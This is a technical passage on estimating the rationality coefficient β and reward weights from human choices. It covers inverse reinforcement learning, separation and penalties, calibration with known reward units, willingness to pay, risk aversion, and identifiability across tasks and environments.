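The effect appears in a small problem where a person can go left and get nothing, or go right and then pick an item with +1 or −1 of some feature. Going right has a Q* of |θ|, since the person can then pick the better item. If the person goes left once in ten demonstrations, takes the +1 item five times and takes the −1 item four times, the log-likelihood has a peak of −12.05 at w = 0.46 and a lower one of −12.77 at w = −0.27, with a dip to −13.17 at zero between them. An optimiser that starts on the negative side will converge to the lower peak, which implies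 that the person dislikes the feature, so it is sensible to start from several points.

With the soft planner, the log-likelihood of the same ten demonstrations has a single peak at w = 0.15. When outcomes are certain, this planner's step-by-step choices are equivalent to one Boltzmann choice among whole trajectories, and the log-likelihood is concave again.

This does not carry over to uncertain outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood is then not concave in general, even with the soft planner. A related method, min-max IRL, remains a convex problem. It selects the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable total of reward and entropy. But it may need more demonstrations for the same accuracy, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both efficient and practical to compute in this setting.

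### Standard errors

If a person picks the better option with frequency p in n comparisons of the same kind, the log odds have a standard error of about 1 / √(n p (1 − p)). For the two-feature data, this gives 0.31 for w₁ and 0.23 for w₂.

The delta method converts these into a standard error for β. It treats β as a linear function of w near the estimate, so that

Var(β) ≈ gᵀ Σ g,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of w and g lists the derivatives of β with respect to each weight. Under the length rule, the derivative of ‖w‖ with respect to wₖ is wₖ / ‖w‖, which is θₖ. The two features come from separate comparisons, so their errors are independent, and the formula becomes

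SE(β) ≈ √(θ₁² s₁² + θ₂² s₂²) = √(0.80 × 0.095 + 0.20 × 0.051) ≈ 0.29.

So β = 2.23 with a standard error of 0.29, and the usual 95% interval runs from 1.65 to 2.80. The profile interval sits slightly higher because the log-likelihood falls more slowly above the peak than below it. For the direction of θ, the same method gives

SE(angle) ≈ √(θ₂² s₁² + θ₁² s₂²) / β ≈ 0.11 radians,

or about 6 degrees. Dividing by β makes sense, because the choices of a person who chooses nearly at random contain little information about the direction of θ.

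Both the estimate of β and its standard error depend on the normalisation. The estimate is 2.99 with a standard error of 0.38 under the absolute-sum rule, and 0.99 with a standard error of 0.23 when the second weight is set to 1. The relative error is 13% under the first two conventions and 23% under the last, which uses only the weaker feature to set the scale.

### Separation

Suppose the person answers only ten questions, five about each feature, and picks the option with more of the feature every time. Any θ with two positive weights then makes all ten choices optimal, a condition called separation. The best θ is (0.71, 0.71) at every β, and the log-likelihood is −4.0 at β = 1, −1.1 at β = 3 and −0.01 at β = 10. It keeps rising towards zero as β grows, so the estimate of β is infinite.

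This can happen even if the person is not perfectly consistent. Someone whose true w is (1.99, 0.99), and so β = 2.23, has an 11% chance of answering all ten questions that way. An infinite estimate is much more likely than that, because it only requires all five answers about one feature to agree. If the answers about feature 1 agree and those about feature 2 are mixed, a θ that ignores feature 2 makes every choice optimal, counting ties as optimal. The chance that at least one feature has five matching answers is about 63%. With 100 questions per feature, the chance that all the answers about either feature match is negligible.

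Finite estimates exist only if no weighted sum of the features separates the two outcomes, a general condition that *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* attributes to Albert and Anderson. Strong effects and small samples both make separation more likely. In reward learning, a strong effect corresponds to a high β, so the people who choose most consistently are the most likely to get an infinite estimate. When each option has its own reward, a single unbeaten option is enough to cause this, because its estimated reward grows without limit, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes.

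Software often gives no warning of the problem. The optimiser stops when the likelihood has nearly stopped improving and returns whatever large value it has reached. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends checking for extremely large standard errors as a simple test. Linear programming can also detect separation. The profile still rules out low values of β. With the same cut-off of 1.92, the ten choices give β a lower limit of about 2.2 and no upper limit, although the cut-off is only rough with so few data.

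One remedy is to penalise large weights, which is equivalent to using a prior that makes them less plausible. A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)‖w‖² from the log-likelihood, where the researcher picks the strength λ. Firth's correction adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the choices provide about the weights. This correction is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior, and it always gives finite estimates. In the ten-choice example, it has the same effect as adding half a choice in each direction for each feature, giving 5.5 choices against 0.5.

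| Method for the ten choices | Estimate of β |
|---|---|
| No penalty | infinite |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 6.60 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 3.99 |
| Firth's correction | 3.39 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.67 |

All the finite values come from the same ten choices. Li and Xu make the general point that under separation, the strength of the penalty mainly determines the size of the estimate. A finite β estimated from separated data therefore shows that the person's β isn't small, but is otherwise weak evidence about them.

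More data makes finite estimates more likely, especially if it comes from harder questions. For static comparisons, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound on the probability that each option in every compared pair wins at least once. This condition is enough for finite estimates if the comparisons link all the options. For five options and a probability of 95%, the bound requires 27 comparisons of each pair if the best option beats the worst 80% of the time, and about 120 if it does so 95% of the time. Fewer may be enough, since the condition is stricter than necessary.

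Questions can also be too hard. When two options differ in reward by d, a comparison contributes d² p (1 − p) to the information about β. This contribution is zero for a tie, because a person who is indifferent picks at random whatever β is. It is highest when the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. But a person answering ten questions of that difficulty has a 42% chance of getting them all right, compared with 6% if they are right 75% of the time. With few questions, it is therefore safer to ask somewhat harder ones.

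Collecting observations until separation disappears is not the best use of a person's time. In simulations, *Bring More Data!* found that collecting extra observations works adequately but is less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original data.

### Why the estimate of β is too high

Even without separation, the length of an estimated w tends to exceed the true length. Errors in individual weights may average out to zero, but their squares do not. If each estimate ŵₖ is correct on average and has standard error sₖ, then

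E‖ŵ‖² = ‖w‖² + Σ sₖ².

If the true weight vector has length 1 and there are 20 features, each with a standard error of 0.3 on its weight, the average squared length of the estimated vector is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8. The root-mean-square length is therefore 1.67, which makes the person look about two-thirds more rational than they are. With the same standard errors, someone who chooses completely at random would typically have an estimated β of about 1.34.

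The same noise affects the estimate of θ. In the 20-feature example, the estimated direction is typically about 53 degrees from the true one. Subtracting Σ sₖ² from the squared length before taking the square root corrects the estimate of β on average, but does not improve the estimate of θ. For the two-feature data, the correction lowers the estimate of β only slightly, from 2.23 to 2.19.

The error in the estimate of β also depends on how the reward is normalised. If one feature has all the weight in the 20-feature example, the true β under the absolute-sum rule is 1, but the average estimate is about 5.5. Fixing that feature's weight at 1 instead avoids adding up the noise in the other features' estimated weights.

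The assumption that each ŵₖ is correct on average is optimistic. *Improving the analysis of composite endpoints in rare disease trials* explains that maximum-likelihood estimates in small logistic regressions are biased away from zero, which is why Firth's correction shrinks them. Whether a sample counts as small depends on the number of features. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 responses with 800 features. The estimated coefficients were centred on about 1.5 times their true values, and their actual standard error was about 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted by standard theory.

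The true coefficients in the simulation have a root-mean-square size of 5. Multiplying them by 1.5 and adding noise with a standard deviation of 4.75 raises this to about 8.9, so β under the length rule would be roughly 1.8 times its true value. Sur and Candès also found that the fitted model is overconfident, often predicting near-certain outcomes where the true probabilities are moderate.

A researcher could instead estimate θ from half of the choices and then fit β to the other half with that θ fixed. This prevents β from rising to fit noise in the first half, but it tends to give too low a value because errors in θ make the person's choices look more random than they are. In the 20-feature example, halving the data used to estimate θ raises the standard error of each weight from 0.3 to about 0.42, and β would come out near 0.47. The two methods err in opposite directions, and a large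 gap between their estimates of β suggests that the data do not determine it well.

### What a penalty does to β

Researchers often add a ridge penalty to keep estimated weights small. Under the length rule ‖w‖ equals β, so

(λ/2)‖w‖² = (λ/2)β².

The penalty depends only on β. Under the absolute-sum rule, so does the lasso penalty λ Σ|wₖ|, which equals λβ. A researcher who thinks of either penalty as a mild preference for small rewards is assuming that the person is less rational.

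For the two-feature data, each value of λ selects a row of the profile table, which gives β and the best θ for that β. A λ of 1.4 gives β = 2, a λ of 7.2 gives β = 1.5, and a λ of 20.6 gives β = 1. Firth's correction, which has a fixed strength, gives β = 2.19. Anyone reporting β from a penalised fit should therefore also report the penalty and, preferably, the unpenalised profile.

A low β can still be useful for learning the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method that requires the researcher to supply β. The experiment used gridworld demonstrators at four levels of rationality, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when given a β lower than the true one. This is the usual benefit of shrinkage with little data, and it means that the β that works best for learning the reward may not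 accurately describe the person.

### What recent theory assumes about the temperature

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study how accurately one can recover a reward from demonstrations when the person follows the soft planner. They usually write the model with a temperature, 1/β. None of those described here estimates the temperature together with the reward.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, treat the temperature λ and the discount factor γ as known. Their method first estimates the person's choice probabilities π(a | s) by penalised maximum likelihood, without using a reward. It then takes λ log π(a | s) as a provisional reward. Adding f(s) − γ E[f(s′)] to this reward, for any function f of the situation, gives another reward that implies the same behaviour. Among all these rewards, the method selects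 the one with the smallest mean square over the situations and actions in the person's behaviour.

The recovered reward is exactly proportional to λ, and the bound on its squared error is proportional to λ² for a given set of candidate policies. With λ set to 1, the reward could be normalised by dividing it by its size, and that size would be an estimate of β. Since the method picks the smallest compatible reward, this would be the smallest β that any compatible reward could give under that measure of size.

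In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) set the temperature to 1, because it can't be identified separately from the reward's scale, and express rewards in the resulting units. They also fix the average reward in each situation under a reference policy. This removes the freedom to add f(s) − γ E[f(s′)] to the reward, but it does not fix the scale if the average is set to zero. Their main contribution is a method for computing valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, even when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the choice probabilities. The method could probably give such an interval for the size of the normalised reward, as long as that size isn't close to zero, though they don't present it as an estimate of rationality.

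Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also hold the temperature fixed, and they limit the length of θ. When outcomes are deterministic and the model is correct, their formulas imply that the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the person's behaviour and the fitted behaviour approaches d / (2n), for d features and n demonstrations. With 20 features and 100 demonstrations, it is about 0.1 at any temperature.

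Under separation, the maximum length keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate stops at that maximum, so the maximum determines β. Belomestny and colleagues avoid infinite estimates in a similar way, by requiring every candidate policy to give each action a minimum probability.

Researchers sometimes normalise the reward without estimating β. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several imperfect demonstrators and require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. Their method needs no β because it uses an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible. They compare it with a maximum-entropy method that gives each demonstrator a separate coefficient, set in advance from the same limits. They prove that the maximum-entropy method's error can stay constant in cases where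 their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. The proof assumes coefficients fixed in this way, so it does not show how the maximum-entropy method would perform if it estimated them.

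## Fixing the scale with known reward units

Normalising the reward fixes the value of β only by convention. If the researcher knows some of the rewards in points or dollars, the unit comes from outside the model, and β describes how strongly the person responds to one point or one dollar. In calibration, the researcher supplies a complete reward function for the person to follow. The researcher can also use a single component with a known value, usually a price, or offer some options with known payoffs alongside the options of interest.

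### Calibration and the pooled likelihood

When the person follows a calibration reward r′, the only unknown in the likelihood is β:

ℓ_cal(β) = Σᵢ [β r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β r′(c))]

Here cᵢ is the person's i-th choice, and the inner sum is over the options c available at that choice. As before, the estimate is infinite if every choice was optimal.

Suppose a researcher asks a person to choose using only feature 1, which earns one point per unit. In 100 comparisons between options one point apart, the person picks the better option 80 times. The estimate of β is then log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 per point, with a standard error of 0.25.

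Now suppose the same person made the choices in the earlier two-feature example, this time following their own reward. Those choices gave w = (1.99, 0.99). If the person's β is still 1.39, then θ = w / β = (1.44, 0.72), so one unit of feature 1 is worth 1.44 points to them.

The pooled log-likelihood adds the two sets of choices together, with the same β in both terms:

ℓ(β, θ) = ℓ_cal(β) + ℓ_target(βθ)

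The two-stage method instead maximises ℓ_cal alone, fixes β at the resulting estimate, and then fits θ to the target choices.

If θ can have any size, the two methods give the same estimates. For any β, θ = w / β fits the target choices as well as possible, so the target choices don't affect the estimate of β. The reported uncertainty can still differ between the methods. In this example, treating the calibrated β as exact gives a standard error of 0.22 for θ₁, but including the error in β raises it to 0.34.

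The pooled and two-stage estimates can differ if θ must have length 1, because the target choices then contain information about β too. In the example, the target choices alone give β = 2.23 and the calibration choices alone give 1.39. The pooled estimate is 1.80, with θ = (0.88, 0.48), while the two-stage estimate stays at 1.39, with θ = (0.87, 0.50). Pooling uses more data to estimate β, but with the two-stage method, a mistake in the model of the target task, such as a missing feature, cannot distort β.

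Both methods assume that β is the same in the two tasks, which may be false. Following someone else's point table takes memory and concentration that choosing for oneself does not. But people may be more careful when they know the researcher can mark their answers.

If both rewards have a fixed size, data can contradict the assumption that β is the same in both tasks. In the example, fitting a separate β to each task raises the maximum log-likelihood by 2.4, which is more than the usual 5% cut-off of 1.92. If θ is free, no such test exists. For example, if the person's β doubles to 2.77 when they follow their own reward, their true weights are (0.72, 0.36). The calibrated estimates are then double the true weights, but the fit is just as good.

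### A test of calibration in a gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues used the two-stage method to measure how much a well-chosen β improves reward learning. Their main experiments simulated people in a 10-by-10 gridworld with tiles of four colours and a goal in one corner. Each reward function assigned a number to each colour, and the vector of these four numbers had length 1. The program's candidates were 1,000 such reward functions, spread over a grid.

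The program used three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons and e-stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. For each type, it estimated β from five responses to each of four random calibration rewards. It then held β fixed and used five more responses to infer an unknown reward.

The main measure was regret, which compares a robot that plans using the posterior mean reward to one that plans using the true reward. A regret of zero means the robot did as well as possible, and a regret of one means it did no better than random behaviour.

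The mean error in β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for e-stops. Ghosal and colleagues call the procedure highly accurate, but they report these errors without the true values of β. Even at the ideal difficulty, 20 comparisons estimate β with a standard error of about a third of its value. An average absolute error of 0.06 would therefore be surprisingly small for someone with β = 1, but not for someone with β = 0.2.

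The experiment compared three versions of the program: one with the fitted β, a default with β = 1, and an "oracle" with the true β. When the simulated people chose very noisily, the fitted version had much lower regret than the default and came close to the oracle. When the default β was too low, it raised regret only slightly but increased the squared error of the estimated rewards. Setting β too low is therefore safer for choosing actions than for measuring how much someone cares about each colour.

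### Why overestimating β can be worse

Three propositions in the paper offer an explanation for this asymmetry, though two of them need stronger assumptions than the paper states.

According to the first proposition, if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any finite β. The proof uses only the numerator of the choice probability. It works if the denominator is the same for every candidate reward and no candidate gives the chosen option a higher reward than the true reward does. Without those conditions, the proposition can fail. In the earlier example of ten unanimous answers, a perfectly rational person with θ = (0.89, 0.45) would have given those answers, but the best-fitting θ was (0.71, 0.71) at every positive β.

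The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. With a uniform prior and β = 0, all rewards remain equally plausible. As β goes to infinity, the posterior after one choice excludes every reward under which that choice was a mistake. The proof covers these two extremes, but confidence need not rise steadily between them. For example, if two candidate rewards make the chosen option better by 1 and by 3, the posterior probability of the second reward is 50% at β = 0, 57% at β = 1, and almost exactly 50% again at β = 10.

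The third proposition applies whenever the person's choice is suboptimal under the true reward. If the choice falls short of the best option by d, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βd). For d = 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5. A program that assumes a high β can therefore almost rule out the true reward after one mistake, if some other reward makes the mistake look sensible.

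This last result is a good reason to avoid overestimating β. The broader advice to err on the low side is supported mainly by the simulations. In one that simulated people who gave too little weight to the future, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default closer to the fitted version, and raising it to 5 made the default worse.

### Choosing which feedback to request

A robot that can choose its questions also needs β to predict which answers will be informative. In the gridworld, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when β was low, and demonstrations gave more when it was high, even though β was the same for both types of feedback. A person giving a noisy demonstration may pick any of many trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward, but a well-designed comparison leaves those trajectories out.

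In one experiment, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops. Using the correct values to select questions mattered a great deal, because a robot undervalued comparisons when it assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback. In another experiment, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, but the robot assumed β = 10 for all three. In that case, the correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for selecting questions.

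### Simulated people with biases

Calibration could still help when no β describes the person exactly. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three systematic biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias attended mainly to the most intense moments of a trajectory. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and a negative setting of the optimism parameter produced pessimists. All of them chose with β = 1 according to their distorted values. The oracle in this experiment knew the exact bias.

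For demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret under the myopic and extremal biases, but often left a large gap to the oracle. It did not help with optimism, where regret rose as the bias grew stronger. When a simulated person had both a myopic and an extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 for the default, 0.11 for the fitted version and 0.05 for the oracle. The standard errors were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, so the improvement over the default is clearer than the remaining gap to the oracle. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons, but it helped with myopic e-stops only slightly and not significantly. Results for the myopic and extremal biases were similar with a simulated car on a three-lane road.

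The failure with optimism bears on the assumption that β is the same across rewards. When the researchers fitted β separately for each possible reward, the estimates varied much more for optimists than for myopic people, so an optimist's β calibrated on one reward was less likely to suit another. For very strong optimism or pessimism, no reward fitted the behaviour well at any β.

With severe myopia, the program did worse than the oracle even though the fitted β hardly changed between rewards and the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely. Nearly all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour equally well, so the choices contained little information about which one was true.

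### The study with seven people

The experiment with real people used the same gridworld. Seven participants, aged 21 to 58, each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour.

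The researchers left out each reward in turn, estimated a participant's β from the other four, and then tried to infer the missing one, for a total of 35 trials. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a robot that chose between the two feedback types (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

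These p-values come from a small sample, and the trials are not independent, because each participant contributed five and the same responses helped calibrate several of them. A more basic limitation is that participants could see every reward on the screen, including the one the program had to infer. The study therefore shows that β can carry over from one set of instructions to another, but it does not test whether β carries over from instructions to a person's own preferences, which a robot in ordinary use would need.

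Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to "incept" a reward into someone's head, and they leave other ways of fitting β to future work. One option that Ghosal and colleagues suggest but did not try is the one mentioned earlier, marginalising over an unknown reward. This would mean maximising

L(β) = Σ P(r) × P(choices | r, β),

where the sum runs over the candidate rewards. With 1,000 candidates, the calculation would be easy. And since all of them have length 1, β would have a definite value without any calibration.

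### Money as the unit

People often make choices in which the researcher knows one component of the reward, the price. Write the reward in dollars as θ·x − p, where p is the price and x lists the option's other features. Multiplying by β gives

βθ·x − βp.

The price coefficient in a fitted logit model is therefore −β, and β has units of one over dollars. Dividing the other coefficients by β gives θ, the dollar value of one unit of each feature. Economists call these values willingness to pay.

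For example, suppose a model of a passenger's choices between trains has coefficients of −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per dollar. Then β is 0.50 per dollar, and the passenger would pay $0.20 to save a minute, or $12 an hour.

In its course slides, Choice Modelling Academy (2025) writes this model in two ways. In "utility space", each feature and the cost have their own coefficients. In "willingness-to-pay space", the cost coefficient multiplies a sum that is already in money. The two forms are mathematically equivalent if the coefficients are the same for everyone. CRAN's software guide *Utility Models in the Preference & WTP Space* notes that they generally give the same estimates in that case.

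This is mathematically the same as the earlier convention of setting one weight to −1. Because a dollar is the same unit in every study, estimates of the value of a minute can be compared across experiments. Comparing β between people is harder, because a dollar may matter less to one person than to another. For example, a second passenger with coefficients of −0.05 per minute and −0.25 per dollar seems half as consistent as the first and places the same value on a minute. A third passenger, with −0.10 and −0.25, is as sensitive to time as the first but cares half as much about money. The second and third passengers both have β = 0.25 per dollar, but only the second is less responsive than the first to both time and money.

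Models of whole populations have to account for such differences. One shortcut is to give everyone the same price coefficient, but that also gives everyone the same β. Scarpa, Thiene and Train (2008) explain in *Utility in Willingness to Pay Space* that differences in scale then appear as differences in willingness to pay. With the price coefficient held at −0.50, the second passenger would seem to value a minute at $0.10 instead of $0.20.

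Allowing the price coefficient to vary avoids this mistake but makes willingness to pay a ratio of two varying quantities, which can become enormous if some people's price coefficients are close to zero. The alternative is to specify how willingness to pay varies and let β vary separately. In *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to Pay Space*, Train and Weeks (2005) point out that the two approaches are equivalent in general, since any distribution in one form has a counterpart in the other. The approaches differ in practice because researchers pick convenient distributions, such as the normal, whose counterparts are usually awkward.

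Evidence is mixed on whether models work better with distributions on the utility coefficients or on willingness to pay. Train and Weeks found that models with distributions on the coefficients fitted their data better but implied less reasonable willingness to pay. In Scarpa and colleagues' study of people's choices of sites to visit in the Alps, models with distributions on willingness to pay fitted better and produced fewer extremely large values.

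### Options with known payoffs

A researcher can also compare an option of unknown value with known amounts. Suppose a person picks a mug over $4 in 88% of choices, and picks it over $8 in 27%. If u is the value of the mug in dollars, then

β (u − 4) = log(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99

β (u − 8) = log(0.27 / 0.73) = −0.99

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4β = 2.99, so β is 0.75 per dollar and the mug is worth $6.67. One known amount would not be enough, because it gives only one log odds, which cannot determine both u and β. A third amount provides a check. The person should pick the mug over $6 about 62% of the time, and a very different frequency would suggest that the model is wrong.

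A researcher who estimated β from easy choices, such as one between $4 and $8, would get a value far too high for harder choices, such as the one between the mug and $6. With β = 0.75, a person would take the $4 about 5% of the time, but in reality hardly anyone does. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, notes a similar weakness in models of choices between lotteries, which predict that people pick a plainly worse lottery much more often than they do. His model therefore includes a probability that the person's attention lapses, which is the same for every pair of lotteries, and treats lapses as the only source of error when one lottery is plainly better.

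### When the utility of money is curved

The mug calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. Economists often assume instead that extra dollars matter less as the amount grows. A common formula for the utility of an amount z is

u(z) = z^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ),

or log z when ρ = 1. The number ρ measures risk aversion. At ρ = 0 utility is a straight line, and at larger values the person is more reluctant to gamble. The choice model then multiplies β by expected utility, which is the average utility of a lottery's outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

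Knowing the payoffs in dollars is no longer enough to know the rewards, since these also depend on ρ. Consider a choice described by Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*. A gamble pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, and the alternative is a certain $5. Suppose that a person takes the gamble 10% of the time. Each row of this table fits that frequency exactly:

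| ρ | Expected utility of the sure $5 minus that of the gamble | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 5.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 5.11 |

The person might be nearly risk-neutral and very consistent, or more risk-averse and less consistent. They might also be strongly risk-averse and very consistent, as in the last two rows. Large values of ρ shrink all the utilities, so β has to grow to compensate.

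Fixing β does not solve the problem. With β = 1, the probability of taking the gamble falls as ρ increases, reaches a minimum of 22% at ρ = 0.75, and then rises again, so it is 23% at both ρ = 0.57 and ρ = 1. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that such a reversal occurs for every pair in which one lottery is riskier and neither is better outright. The reversal also limits how much risk aversion maximum likelihood can detect. With β = 1, the best estimate for the person who gambles 10% of the time is ρ = 0.75, however much they dislike risk. As the payoffs grow, this limit moves towards the ρ at which the two lotteries are equally good, 0.19 here.

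Further choices can separate β from ρ. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies the utility difference by 10^(1−ρ), and if β stays the same, the log odds change by the same factor. A person who still takes the gamble 10% of the time must then have ρ = 1 and β = 1.83. If β instead doubles at the higher stakes, the same two frequencies imply ρ = 1.30.

Wilcox estimated β and ρ for each of 53 people, who had each made 500 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to £150. The estimates of log β and ρ lay close to a straight line with a slope of 4.24, so β was about 69 times larger for each extra unit of ρ. People would show this pattern if they responded similarly to an extra pound when the amount was around £69. An extra pound there adds 69^(−ρ) to utility, and a β proportional to 69^ρ cancels that factor. A person with a higher β in these data was therefore not necessarily more careful,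 because much of the difference may come from the unit of utility, which changes with ρ.

To deal with this, Wilcox's contextual utility model divides the difference in expected utility by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the pair. This fixes the unit separately for each question, so β measures how strongly the person responds to a difference as large as that gap. Under this model, if two people have the same β, the more risk-averse one is more likely to pick the safer of two lotteries with three possible outcomes and equal average payoffs. On lottery choices collected by Hey and Orme, the model explained people's choices at least as well as its rivals did, and its advantage was larger for prediction.

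However, under contextual utility with the formula for u(z) above, multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. Changing the stakes therefore no longer helps separate β from ρ, and the researcher needs lotteries with different probabilities or different ratios between payoffs. Apesteguia and Ballester also object that contextual utility does not solve the problem for lotteries with more than three possible outcomes.

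Their own solution is to put the randomness in ρ instead of in the utilities. The person's risk aversion varies from choice to choice, and each time they take whichever lottery is better at that moment. With logistic noise, the probability of taking the gamble is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (ρ* − ρ))),

where ρ* = 0.19 is the level at which the gamble and the $5 are equally good. A higher ρ now always makes the gamble less likely. But β has become a measure of how stable the person's risk aversion is, and its value is not comparable with a β that multiplies utility.

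Where the noise enters the model also affects the estimate of ρ. In data from 253 people, the standard model gave ρ = 0.66 and the model with random risk aversion gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Discount rates can cause the same kind of reversal if the options pay the same today and differ only later. In practice, the choice of model mattered much less for discount rates, with the two models giving annual estimates of 0.27 and 0.26 from the same experiment.

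## Sharing a coefficient across tasks or a reward across people

Few tasks have a price, and few people would complete a calibration exercise for every task a robot might do for them. A researcher can use one price or calibration exercise for several tasks by assuming that a person has the same β in all of them, or for several people by assuming that they have the same reward. Each assumption reduces the number of unknowns.

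### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a person makes choices in K tasks, each with its own reward over d features. If the choices are varied enough, they determine the scaled weights w in every task, giving Kd numbers. With a separate β for each task, there are Kd + K unknowns, so the researcher needs K anchors. If all tasks share the same β, there are Kd + 1 unknowns and one anchor is enough. Without that anchor, the choices still determine the sizes of the tasks' rewards relative to one another, but not their common scale, because dividing β by c and multiplying every task's reward by c leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

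The train passenger in the earlier example had a price coefficient of −0.50, which gave β = 0.50 per dollar. The same passenger now compares motions of a robot arm, and those choices give w = (2, 1). The motions have no price, but if β is the same, the reward weights are (4, 2) in dollars per unit. As with calibration, the choices would not show whether β differed between the two tasks.

Sharing β across tasks and also fixing every reward's length at 1 is more restrictive than necessary. The length of w then equals β, so it must be the same in every task. Ghosal and colleagues' simulated people met this condition by construction. A real person who cares more about one task than another would violate it.

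When N people share one reward, person i's scaled weights are wᵢ = βᵢθ. There are d + N unknowns, and again one anchor is missing. If w is (2, 1) for Ana and (1, 0.5) for Ben, then Ana's coefficient is twice Ben's in any unit of reward. The coefficients could be 2 and 1, or 20 and 10. An anchor for either person fixes both coefficients.

| What the researcher assumes | Unknowns | Anchors needed |
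|---|---|---|
| One person, K tasks, a β for each task | Kd + K | K |
| One person, K tasks, one β | Kd + 1 | 1 |
| N people, each with their own reward and β | Nd + N | N |
| N people, one reward, a β for each person | d + N | 1 |
| N people, K tasks, one reward per task, a β for each person | Kd + N | 1 |

The last row requires some overlap between people's tasks. If Ana does tasks 1 and 2 and Ben does tasks 2 and 3, one anchor fixes both coefficients and all three rewards, because both of them do task 2. If they have no task in common, each needs an anchor.

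People's choices can show that they do not share a reward. A third person with w = (1, 1) cannot have the same θ as Ana and Ben, because (1, 1) is not a multiple of (2, 1). In general, if N people share a reward, their choices must satisfy (N − 1)(d − 1) such conditions. With a single feature (d = 1) there are none, since any two positive numbers are multiples of each other. But choices cannot show that Ana's and Ben's rewards differ in size, even if Ben cares half as much about everything.

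### Observing one reward in more environments

When a person plans ahead, the log odds of an action combine its immediate reward with the value of the situation it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this hides. They assume the soft planner with a temperature λ (1/β), and show that choices leave open the whole family of rewards from which Belomestny and colleagues' method picks one:

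r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Since v can be any function of the situation, n situations leave n numbers free.

Cao and colleagues' remedy is to observe behaviour under the same reward in a second environment, where people discount the future differently or where actions lead to different states. If the two environments differ enough, only one reward explains the behaviour in both, up to an added constant. They differ enough when a particular set of linear equations has only trivial solutions. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations nearly have other solutions, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

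The theorem takes λ as known. If λ is unknown, multiplying λ, r and v by the same positive number leaves the equation true with the same π. The same rescaling works in every environment, so adding environments does not help determine λ.

A small example shows what a second environment achieves. Opening a door gives a person some immediate reward a and leads to a prize worth v, while staying put is worth nothing. When the prize is certain, the log odds of opening the door are 1.5. In another environment the prize is there only half the time, and the log odds are 1.0. So

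β (a + v) = 1.5

β (a + 0.5v) = 1.0

which gives βv = 1.0 and βa = 0.5. The second environment has separated the pleasure of opening the door from the value of the prize. But the rewards are 0.5 and 1 if β = 1, and 5 and 10 if β = 0.1. Both versions predict log odds of 0.7 when the prize has a 20% chance of being there, and they agree for every other chance too.

Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Amin and others, which used several environments but no entropy term and recovered the reward only up to a shift and a scaling. The results differ because Cao and colleagues take λ as known, which fixes the reward's scale.

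Observing an agent with different partners can take the place of observing it in a second environment, because the partners change what its actions lead to. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies agents who care about their own reward plus some multiple of the average reward of the others in their group. This multiple, the agent's altruism level, can be negative. If the groups differ enough, the agents' choices determine every altruism level exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant.

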